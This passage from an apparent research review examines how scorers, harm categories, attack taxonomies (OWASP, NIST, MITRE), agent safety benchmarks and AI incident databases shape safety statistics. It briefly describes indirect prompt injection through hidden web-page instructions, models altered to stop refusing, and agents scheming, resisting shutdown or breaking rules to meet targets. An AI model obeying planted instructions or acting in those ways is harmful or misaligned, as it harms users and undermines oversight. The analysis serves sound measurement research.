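| JailbreakBench | The response contains specific harmful details | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The same answers have an unsafe rate of 97% or 12%, depending on the scorer. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer uses ChatGLM2-6B, a small, old model, as its judge and flags almost anything that resembles an answer. The comparability ratio between the two scorers is about 8, but it would be useless for correcting scores because nearly every model is close to the maximum under the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Its results therefore contain almost no information about which models would do well under a stricter definition. Khan and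 Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out of the analyses that depend on telling models apart.

A model's unsafe rate typically varied more between scorers than between sets of prompts. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, and 9.9 points when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed.

The evidence that scorers affect results more than prompts do is modest. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, with a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. The choice of benchmarks may also have reduced the effect of the prompts, because all five benchmarks took their categories from similar policies. Prompts could differ more between benchmarks with less similar categories, such as one that covers elections and one that doesn't.

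Some scorers varied less across prompt sets than others, with standard deviations of 0.056 for JailbreakBench's scorer, 0.090 for HEx-PHI's, 0.139 for HarmEval's and 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the low variation of the first two to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. But a scorer that flags few responses has less room to vary, so JailbreakBench's low standard deviation isn't evidence that its judgements are more accurate.

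Agreement between scorers also depended on how the prompts were constructed. Scorers agreed most about responses to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose makers had selected requests with specific, checkable answers. They disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had filtered for toxic wording. Many of the hardest cases concerned privacy, such as prompts about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers penalised any substantial explanation, while others penalised only step-by-step instructions.

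Gringras found a similar effect on one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether models refuse the right requests. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. When Gringras replaced this keyword method with a judge model, agreement between the two methods was low, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The keyword method would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, the measured rate at which intermediate steps leaked information was 39.3% with the keyword method and 4.4% with the judge model.

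### Do two "privacy" scores measure the same thing?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested whether benchmarks that have a category with the same name, such as privacy, agree on which models handle it badly. They used the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959 to check whether a test measures the trait it is named after or mostly reflects the method of testing. In this case, the traits are harm categories and the methods are benchmarks.

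The calculation starts by ranking the 13 models by their unsafe rates in one category of one benchmark. Two such rankings can then be compared with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. ρ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two benchmarks rank four models identically except that the first two swap places, the squared rank differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

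Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated two averages for each category:

- The convergent correlation compares the same category in different benchmarks, such as privacy in HarmEval with privacy in another benchmark.
- The discriminant correlation compares the category with other categories in the same benchmark, such as privacy in HarmEval with fraud in HarmEval.

If a category measures something distinct, models' scores on it should correlate more strongly with their scores on the same category in another benchmark (the convergent correlation) than with their scores on other categories in the same benchmark (the discriminant correlation). If the discriminant correlation is higher, a model's rank depends more on which benchmark was used than on which harm was tested.

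| Category | Convergent | Discriminant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
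| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

Four categories narrowly pass the test. With 13 models, a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance, so there is little meaningful difference between fraud, which passes, and malware, which fails. The gap between the first seven categories and the last three is much clearer. A model that ranks as one of the safest for privacy on one benchmark may rank in the middle or lower on another.

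The discriminant correlations are high in every category. Within one benchmark, models that do badly on fraud also tend to do badly on malware and adult content. This suggests that the category scores largely reflect a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. Three of the 13 models had been "abliterated", or altered to stop refusing, which probably raised all the correlations because such models would do badly in almost any category.

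Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this analysis exploratory, mainly because they matched categories by label without checking whether the prompts under a shared label concern the same harm. The low figure for privacy could mean that the benchmarks define privacy differently, as some risk frameworks do. It could also mean that the scorers apply different thresholds to the same kind of request, which fits their disagreements about surveillance cameras and data breaches. Either way, the shared label isn't enough to justify comparing the scores. Fixing the first problem would require re-sorting the prompts under common definitions, while fixing the second would require a common scorer.

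The study's design also can't show which part of a scorer, such as its judge model or its cut-off, caused a difference. The study tested only open models, and the four standard ones had just 7 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may give longer and more nuanced answers, which could make scorers disagree more.

### Which rankings hold up?

Unsafe rates can change a lot without changing the order of the models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the models under each combination of prompts and scorer, from 1 for the least safe to 13 for the safest. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. Google's Gemma 2 always ranked between 11 and 13, and two of the abliterated models always ranked between 1 and 4. Models in the middle moved much more. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across a span of nine positions. Another finance model and a medical model,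 Meditron3, each moved across six.

This finding offers some reassurance to anyone who uses benchmarks to find very unsafe models. If a model complies with nearly everything, almost any list of harms will probably reveal it, as long as the scorer can distinguish between models. But the finding is weaker than it sounds, because the sample included models that people had deliberately altered to stop refusing, and these unsurprisingly ranked near the bottom. A model at either end of a ranking can also move in only one direction, which limits how much its rank can vary.

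A company choosing between several leading models has a harder problem, because their scores are often close. Gringras's results suggest that even first place can change. Five models answered the same 70 sycophancy questions, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the multiple-choice version, with 57% safe answers to Opus 4.6's 42%, but Opus led the open version, 75% to 60%. Meta's Llama 4 came last in both. The two versions used different scorers, so the change in order can't be attributed to the question format alone. The models were API versions from February 2026, and newer models have since overtaken them. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus, one of the models tested, and recommends that an independent team repeat the study.

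Gringras then estimated how well a model's average score over the four benchmarks would predict its position on others. The method, generalizability theory, comes from educational testing, where researchers ask whether a student's mark would be similar with other questions or another examiner. It yields a coefficient between 0 and 1:

G = stable variance between models / (stable variance between models + variance from changing conditions)

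The second term in the denominator is the part of the differences between models that depends on the benchmark or set-up, after averaging. If it is three times the stable part, G is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25.

Gringras's estimate was 0.251, close to this example. The largest source of random variation, at 58.8%, was that different models did well on different benchmarks. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, mainly because only five models had complete data, so the average could be anywhere from worthless to quite reliable. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite the study as showing "near-zero" generalizability. That matches the coefficient of 0.00 that Gringras got before excluding faulty records, but the corrected data don't support so strong a claim.

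A low coefficient also doesn't mean that any of the four benchmarks is bad, because they measure different things. A model can be unbiased and still flatter its users. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results are more troubling, since their five benchmarks are all meant to measure whether models produce harmful content. In both cases, though, an overall safety score depends on which benchmarks are averaged. Dropping sycophancy alone raised Gringras's estimate of G from 0.25 to 0.58. Adding more benchmarks would help only slowly. Gringras projects that even 12, each run in eight set-ups, would bring the coefficient to just 0.51.

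## What changes when attack types are renamed, split or merged?

Lists of attacks are often organized by method, while most lists of harms are organized by result. Suppose someone hides instructions in a web page, and a chatbot that reads the page then tells a voter the wrong polling date. This incident is election misinformation when classified by result and indirect prompt injection when classified by method, meaning the instructions reached the model through outside content rather than from its user. Both labels are correct, so the counts in a database depend on which one it records.

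The invented example below has 100 incidents. Thirty involved prompt injection and 50 leaked private data, including 20 that did both.

| Labelling rule | Prompt injection | Data leak | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, method first | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| One label, result first | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Both labels allowed | 30 | 50 | 40 |

If the database switched from the first rule to the second, prompt injections would appear to fall by two-thirds.

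Many lists mix categories for attack methods with categories for results. OWASP (2023), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists "Prompt Injection" (a method) beside "Sensitive Information Disclosure" (a result). It also lists "Excessive Agency", a design weakness in which a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. One attack on an email assistant could fit all three. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses ten risk categories, including indirect prompt injection and privacy. It lists the InjecAgent benchmark under both because some of the benchmark's planted instructions tell an agent to steal data.

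### Jailbreak and prompt injection

The programmer Simon Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks on software that mixes a developer's instructions with untrusted text. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a user's text as a command. "Jailbreaking" originally meant removing a manufacturer's restrictions from a phone. Within days of ChatGPT's release that November, users applied the word to getting around the model's safety rules. Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023.

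Later definitions disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's 2023 list treated jailbreaking as another name for direct prompt injection, in which a malicious user overwrites or reveals the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The 2025 edition, quoted in FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025), calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" that makes a model disregard its safety protocols. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes them as "two distinct techniques", although either can help the other succeed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 definition of prompt injection includes even a legitimate user's input if it changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

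These definitions can produce different attack success rates from the same attempts. Suppose 10 of 100 jailbreak attempts succeed, as do 60 of 100 indirect injection attempts. The success rate for "prompt injection" is 60% under IBM's definition and 35% under OWASP's 2025 definition, which includes the jailbreaks. The combined rate also depends on how many attempts of each type testers make. With four jailbreak attempts for every injection attempt, it would be 20%, even if each type succeeded as often as before.

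### Three editions of the OWASP Top 10

OWASP's contributors wrote up 43 threats to applications built on language models for the 2023 list and voted until ten remained. The 2025 edition appeared in November 2024 and the latest in August 2026. The table follows the mapping in Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), and its numbers show each entry's rank.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
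| 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | 1 Prompt Injection | Kept, with a new definition |
| 6 Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 (same name) | 2 (same name) | Kept |
| 8 Excessive Agency | 6 (same name) | 3 (same name) | Kept; gained part of Insecure Plugin Design |
| 5 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | 3 Supply Chain | 4 Supply Chain | Renamed; gained the other part |
| 3 Training Data Poisoning | 4 Data and Model Poisoning | 5 (same name) | Renamed and widened |
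| 4 Model Denial of Service | 10 Unbounded Consumption | 6 (same name) | Renamed and widened |
| 9 Overreliance | 9 Misinformation | 7 Misinformation | Renamed and redefined |
| 2 Insecure Output Handling | 5 Improper Output Handling | 10 (same name) | Renamed; widened in 2026 |
| 10 Model Theft | none | none | Merged into Unbounded Consumption |
| 7 Insecure Plugin Design | none | none | Dropped as an entry; contents divided |
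| none | 7 System Prompt Leakage | 8 Hidden Context Exposure | Added in 2025; renamed and widened in 2026 |
| none | 8 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 9 (same name) | Added in 2025 |

Some of these changes are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes Model Theft as dropped in 2025, while Respan describes it as merged. Both descriptions are partly right. According to SC Media, the 2025 version of Unbounded Consumption covers queries that let an attacker replicate a model. But the 2023 definition of Model Theft also covered unauthorised access to a model, and an intruder can copy a model's files without querying it.

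The 2025 list's System Prompt Leakage category was partly split from prompt injection. The 2023 list's examples of prompt injection include an attacker who gets a model to repeat its system prompt. Suppose a company's testers find 40 prompt injection flaws under the 2023 list, 10 of which only reveal the system prompt. If they sorted the same flaws under the 2025 list, assigning each flaw to one category, they would report 30 prompt injections and 10 leaks. A trend line across the two lists would show prompt injection falling by a quarter and a new threat appearing.

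Joining records by code would cause larger errors, as it would with the Llama Guard codes that Meta renumbered. LLM06 was Sensitive Information Disclosure in 2023, Excessive Agency in 2025 and Unbounded Consumption in 2026. Only LLM01 has kept the same category name in all three editions.

A chart of the ranks would also mislead, because OWASP changed how it calculates them. The first two editions relied on experts' votes. For 2026 the project also collected 7,714 incidents, and its classifiers found 6,639 of them detailed enough to sort, as ReversingLabs reports. Votes counted for three-quarters of the 2026 ranking and incidents for one-quarter. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but the incident data pulled it up, and it rose from ninth in the previous edition to seventh. That rise isn't evidence that misinformation became more common.

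A category's rank also depends on the other risks in the list. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP had widened the category. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent.

Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incident count alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to prevent it, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, and the way incidents are classified might also lower the count. If a report describes a leak without explaining how the attacker caused it, a classifier may file it under Sensitive Information Disclosure even if the attacker used prompt injection. Coding a sample of the incidents by both method and result would show how often this happens.

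In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its 2026 language model list covers models as components of an application and leaves more autonomous systems to the agent list. An analyst who followed only the language model list could see recorded agent failures decline because people had started to file them under the agent list.

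### NIST and MITRE

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published editions of its attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, in January 2024 and March 2025. Both classify attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective and by method.

| | First edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives kept | Availability, integrity, privacy | Same |
| Objective replaced | Abuse violations | Misuse enablement |
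| Methods kept | Supply chain attacks, indirect prompt injection | Same |
| Method renamed and widened | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attacks |
| Added | none | A section on the security of agents |

The first edition discussed jailbreaks under direct prompt injection, while the second moved them to a broader heading. A researcher who counted "prompt injection" studies using each edition's headings could therefore find fewer under the second because jailbreaks had been moved.

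MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and updates it continually instead of issuing a ranked list. ATLAS has separate entries for prompt injection (AML.T0051) and jailbreaking (AML.T0054), and in October 2025 MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacks on agents. The codes don't depend on rank, so MITRE can add entries without renumbering old ones. But a technique added in 2025 has no earlier cases recorded under it unless someone relabels old ones, so a chart would show it starting from zero.

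OWASP's 2026 edition includes a crosswalk from its ten entries to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. Invicti notes that the crosswalk specifies the version of each framework, so a later revision won't silently change what a mapping means.

### Four agent benchmarks, four rankings

Li and colleagues examined 40 safety benchmarks for agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026. They sorted them on six axes:

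- where the pressure to misbehave comes from
- how realistic the environment is
- which tools and powers the agent has
- how the benchmark scores behaviour
- whether it judges single actions, outcomes, patterns or underlying tendencies
- whether it also measures usefulness

On the first axis, the pressure comes from the agent's environment in 13 benchmarks, from its interactions with other agents in nine, from the incentives of the task in eight and from harmful user requests in four. Only six benchmarks test tendencies internal to the agent, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, and all six date from 2025 or 2026. An agent could therefore do well on most of these benchmarks without being tested for whether it resists shutdown.

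Li and colleagues then compared 12 models on four benchmarks. In AgentHarm, users ask for harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench has no attacker and tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet performance targets. The table gives unsafe rates for five of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
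| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no result | 92% | 42% | 16% |
| Tests per model | 50 | 250 | 50 | 78–80 |

They measured the agreement among all four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. Leaving aside an adjustment for ties, the formula is:

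W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's rank total and the average total. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94. Four unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.25 on average, so these four rankings agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

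Li and colleagues also compared the benchmarks in pairs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The strongest correlation was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, but it was not significant after correcting for six comparisons. InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench had a tau of 0.03. The other four values lay between −0.45 and 0.45.

InjecAgent adds little to this comparison because ten of the 12 models tied with an unsafe rate of 0%. An agent can refuse a user's harmful request and still obey instructions hidden in an email, so most of the disagreement between the benchmarks needn't be a contradiction, although Li and colleagues describe the benchmarks' conclusions as contradictory.

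As with the chat benchmarks, how models rank on a combined score depends on the weights. If four-fifths of the tests came from AgentHarm and the rest from AgentDojo, the unsafe rate would be 23% for GPT-5.4 and 67% for Grok 4.20. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 81% for GPT-5.4 and 47% for Grok 4.20.

The gap between AgentDojo and InjecAgent is harder to explain. Both test indirect prompt injection, and they match on four of the six axes, including the method of scoring. Yet GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every test on AgentDojo and none on InjecAgent. Neither the attack label nor the axes predicted this. Li and colleagues argue that the 100% rates reflect real vulnerability, because four of AgentDojo's five simulated workplaces ranked the models similarly, with tau between 0.76 and 0.92. But an error that affected all the workplaces, such as one in the scoring,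 could also make the rankings agree.

### When can attack success rates be compared?

Twelve of the 40 agent benchmarks use the attack success rate or a close variant as their main measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that, if both are met, make a comparison of these rates meaningful.

Conceptual coherence requires attack success rates to estimate comparable quantities. Each rate estimates a probability of success, which depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers pursue, the conditions they work under, and how testers combine repeated attempts. Measurement validity requires the test to measure that probability accurately.

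Renaming an attack category meets both conditions if everything else stays the same. Merging jailbreaks with indirect injections doesn't, because the attacker is the user in a jailbreak and a third party in an indirect injection. The merged rate estimates a different quantity from either of the old rates.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a change in counting can break coherence even if the attack categories stay the same. An earlier study had reported success rates of 0.89 for its own jailbreak method and 0.31 for a rival. For its own method, it collected 392 responses per harmful request, selected the most promising one and judged that. The rival got a single response. If each response has a probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in K responses is:

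1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and there are 392 attempts (K), the chance of at least one success is about 98%, so the comparison couldn't show which method was better. The comparison also shows that many published "attack success rates" are the share of goals achieved, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

Test prompts can make a measurement invalid. One test set had ten prompts about political activities that were meant to violate OpenAI's policy, and its makers reported a success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Much of the reported success may have been ordinary answers to permitted questions.

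The judge model can also make equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. In an example from the paper, attacks actually succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. The error rates below follow from those figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's recall | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 16% | 30% |
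| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The Rogan–Gladen correction from medical testing returns both measured rates to 50%. It requires separate error rates for each system, which Chouldechova and colleagues say jailbreak studies rarely assess. They also recommend reporting a judge's errors by attack method, because some attacks may produce more of the confused replies that judges mistake for successes. If they do, the judge's average error rates for a merged attack type would depend on the mix of attacks in the test.

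Researchers often can't fix such comparisons afterwards because published studies seldom include detailed enough records. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study.

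## How do definitions and counting rules shape AI incident statistics?

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Both projects collect events mainly from the news, but they search it differently and use different rules for what counts as an incident and when two articles describe the same one. These rules also affect the growth rates people cite as evidence that AI is becoming more harmful.

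### From news article to numbered incident

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read instead of searching for them, so the count partly reflects what a small group of people reads.

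Editors then turn the articles into incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules, which date from October 2026. A "report" is a single article, court filing or other source. An "incident" is the editors' summary of one event, with a permanent number and one or more reports attached. The copy of the database that Mengesha and colleagues analysed held 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, or nearly five per incident.

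An editor asks five questions before creating a new number:

- Does the source describe a specific event?
- Did it involve an identifiable AI system?
- Would the harm probably have happened in much the same way without that system?
- Did the event cause harm, or nearly cause it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

If the event qualifies as an incident, the editor searches for an existing entry on it. A later lawsuit, recall or apology normally counts as another report on the original incident.

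An event counts as a "near harm" here if someone outside the AI system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice. An event usually doesn't count if a built-in safeguard prevented the harm, as when a robot detects its own faulty movement and shuts down.

A chatbot's wrong answer usually doesn't count as an incident if nobody relied on it. Under this rule, a false voting date would normally count only if it had a concrete consequence, such as a voter missing the election. The OECD has treated false voting dates as harmful in themselves, so the same answer could count as an incident under one approach but not the other.

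### Incidents, issues and variants

The database at first had no place for dangers that had not yet hurt anyone, and by 2022 a backlog of such reports had built up. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier called "issues", for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected. The OECD calls comparable dangers "hazards". In a blog post with the same title, McGregor and colleagues gave the example of small changes to street signs that can fool image-recognition software, which counted as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

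The boundary between the two tiers can depend on what counts as harm. The database's editors held back at least nine reports about Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints until a report described a known misidentification. They could instead have counted the surveillance itself as a privacy violation, which would have made it an incident immediately. But if Palestinians would have suffered similar harm at checkpoints staffed only by people, the event would have failed the causation test.

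McGregor and colleagues also introduced "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. A variant gets a number under the original incident, so repeated failures of one system need not raise the incident total. Editors would not have had time to write a full entry for every repeated failure, such as each misidentification at a checkpoint, and McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make the number of incidents rise very steeply.

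In 2022, a variant had to share the "same causative factors" as the original incident, but the 2026 guide requires "substantially similar" ones. This change should mean more variants and fewer separate incidents. However, the guide also lets editors create a new incident if merging events would hide distinct actors, places or institutional responses, which has the opposite effect. The combined effect on the count is unknown.

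### Where the growth figures come from

The growth figures in the press mostly come from this database, often through Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index*. The 2026 edition gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. RockCyber, a security firm's blog, says the 2025 edition gave a 56.4% rise for 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Booth presumably means incidents, since the database counts reports separately and holds almost five times as many of them.

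These annual totals appear to count incidents by the date they happened, not the date an editor added them. The database more than doubled in 2022, to slightly over 400 incidents, so editors must have added more than 200 that year. Yet growth of 50% a year to 233 in 2024 implies only about 104 incidents for 2022. Many entries added in 2022 must therefore have described earlier events.

Totals for past years can keep rising as editors find older cases, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 108 incidents that editors added between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve are dated before 2025, including seven from 2024 and one from 2020.

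The 2025 and 2026 editions of the *AI Index* both give 233 incidents for 2024. If that number leaves out the seven late additions, including them would lower 2025 growth from 55% to 51%. The 2025 total will probably rise too, so a complete count could show faster or slower growth.

Some harms have no obvious date. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unclear when the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database counts the whole scandal as one incident, though editors could have justified a separate entry for each family. If an event's date is unknown, the current guide lets editors use the date of a lawsuit or, as a last resort,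 the date of the article, which can move an incident into a later year.

### How the OECD's monitor counts

The OECD's monitor collects and classifies reports mostly with software. It takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. By mid-2026 it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents.

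The two definitions of an incident also differ. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and it classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. The voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped would therefore count as an incident in the AI Incident Database but probably as a hazard in the OECD's monitor. Including hazards with incidents raises the OECD's total by 58%.

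The monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may count articles published further apart as separate events. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist in March, the cyclist sues in June, and a court rules the following year. The monitor could create three entries, one of them in a different year from the crash. The AI Incident Database should have one incident with three or more reports.

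Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, they had one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025, so the increase was threefold instead of nearly tenfold. Overcounting may be worse for this topic than for most, because a death can lead to months of coverage and a lawsuit. The numbers don't show how many of the extra entries came from the four-day window and how many were general articles.

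The monitor automatically collects news in several languages, whereas the AI Incident Database is slower and favours English-language stories. Some of the monitor's additional entries are therefore probably real events that the database missed. Mengesha and colleagues think so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm.

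### One scam network or 80 advertisements?

The AI Incident Database avoids many duplicates, but its editors still have to decide how much one incident should contain. Incident 1236 covers "Quantum AI", an investment scam that reportedly began around 2020 and uses fake videos and fake news sites in many countries. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes work to make this entry the central record for the scam's whole network. But one of the network's fake videos, of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys, is recorded separately as Incident 1207.

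The current guide allows this overlap. A campaign can be one incident, and an event within it can be another if it has, for example, its own date, victim or official response. Under the guide, editors should not create an entry for every post or image, but they use their own judgement about what to enter separately. One article can support both entries, so a single fake video can contribute to two incidents.

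The choice between counting each scam advertisement and counting each scam network can reverse a trend. Suppose a database that counts each advertisement has 200 incidents in year one, none from large scam networks, and 260 in year two, including 80 advertisements from two such networks. If the editors count each network once, year two has 260 − 80 + 2 = 182 incidents, so the total falls instead of rising.

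| Counting rule | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each advertisement is an incident | 200 | 260 | +30% |
| Each network is an incident | 200 | 182 | −9% |
| Each network is an incident, and so are ten well-documented advertisements | 200 | 192 | −4% |

All three results are correct for the same events. A police force that wants to know how many criminal groups are active would prefer the second rule, and an advertising platform might prefer the first, though neither rule counts victims.

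The effect on the actual database is probably smaller than in this example. Atherton cites 15 of the 108 incidents added from November 2025 to January 2026 as variations on the same type of scam, in which a fake celebrity or politician promotes an investment or other product. If one network had been behind all 15, counting by campaign would have reduced the total by 13%, to 94. Several unconnected groups probably ran these scams, which would make the reduction smaller.

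The incidents in this batch also vary widely in size, but each adds one to the total. Incident 1276 concerns an Ottawa couple who lost about 177,000 Canadian dollars, and Incident 1256 concerns 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor. Incident 1300 concerns an investigation into at least 19 occasions on which Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses.

Counts by company also depend on editors' decisions. The database gives each company a page listing its incidents. If editors merge two names after discovering that they refer to the same company, its total rises without any new incidents. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record when they downloaded the data. They also caution that a company may have many incidents because it sells many products, so incident counts don't show which companies are safest.

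### Harm categories for incidents

Researchers add harm categories to these records afterwards, using several different schemes. CSET's scheme distinguishes harms such as financial loss, injury and violations of human rights. Paeth and colleagues, who describe it as an illustration of what annotation can do, report that annotators had applied it to 214 of the more than 750 incidents by 2024. Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covered 188. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, none of the database's taxonomies covered all of its incidents.

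A chart of CSET's categories therefore shows fewer than three in ten of the incidents in the database in 2024. It would represent the rest only if annotators had chosen a typical sample. Even the full database under-represents some harms, such as those inside private companies.

Goals, Methods, and Failures is also limited because it classifies the technical causes of failures. A deepfake used in a scam may involve no technical failure, since the software did what the scammer wanted. As such scams make up more of the database, the scheme will suit a smaller share of it. Sidhu and colleagues raise a similar problem with categories based on technology. In their example, most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Revising the categories often would fix this but make it harder to compare years.

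The AI Incident Tracker, a separate project at MIT, uses a language model to label every incident in the AI Incident Database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the tracker's 13 harm categories. Ten are based on CSET's, and the team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

The model rates old incidents as well as new ones, so the three additional categories include incidents from before the team introduced them. But the model can only identify harms that the reports mention, and journalists may have paid less attention to psychological harm in earlier years. In late 2025 Atherton also wrote that the editors had begun to track harms to "epistemic integrity" more actively, so a later rise in that category could partly reflect their effort.

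The tracker's category counts add up to more than the number of incidents because one incident can cause several kinds of harm. The model rates every incident for each type of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. A count of all incidents with a psychological harm rating would therefore include the entire database.

### How often do annotators agree?

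If two people sort the same incidents differently, a change in the category totals may only reflect who did the sorting. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which they calculate as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators agree on 80% of incidents and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5. For ordered levels such as severity, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a gap of three levels counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

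Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced, but did not eliminate, the differences between annotators using CSET's scheme. They give no figure, but two 2026 projects measured agreement, both on small samples.

For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on labels. The team compared eight language models' classifications with those labels. Mengesha and colleagues had people and a language model judge incidents against two precise questions, one about self-driving cars that caused injury or damage and one about chatbots and self-harm.

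| Judgement | People | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
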